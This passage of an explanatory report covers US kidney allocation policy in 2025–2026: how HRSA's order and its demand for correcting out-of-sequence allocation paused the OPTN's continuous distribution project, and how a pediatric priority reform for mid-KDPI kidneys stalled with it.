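HRSA's order took effect on July 1, 2025. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) says the OPTN should deal with out-of-sequence allocation before writing new allocation rules. At the OPTN committee's July meeting, one member replied that the OPTN could do both at once and that the weighted score would ease many of the same problems.

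Raymond Lynch, who heads HRSA's organ transplant branch, gave a more practical reason that September. Lynch (2025) wrote in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* that the OPTN had limited money and more urgent safety work. Before resuming, the OPTN would have to submit a plan to correct out-of-sequence allocation of lungs and another to monitor the next organ to adopt a score. Lynch gave hearts as the example, so kidneys may not be next.

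The project was still on hold in November 2025, according to the OPTN committee's minutes. OPTN's (2025) draft agenda for the December meeting covered the KDPI and patient education instead. HRSA tied the pause to completing the out-of-sequence work, parts of which were still unfinished in April 2026, and the OPTN has approved no new kidney ranking since.

The delay also stalled a smaller reform that would have given children priority for kidneys with a KDPI of 35 to 85 from donors under 18, some of which suit small recipients despite their scores. The committee had folded this plan into continuous distribution. In July 2025, it discussed reviving the plan as a separate project but did not include it among the ideas it chose to emphasize.
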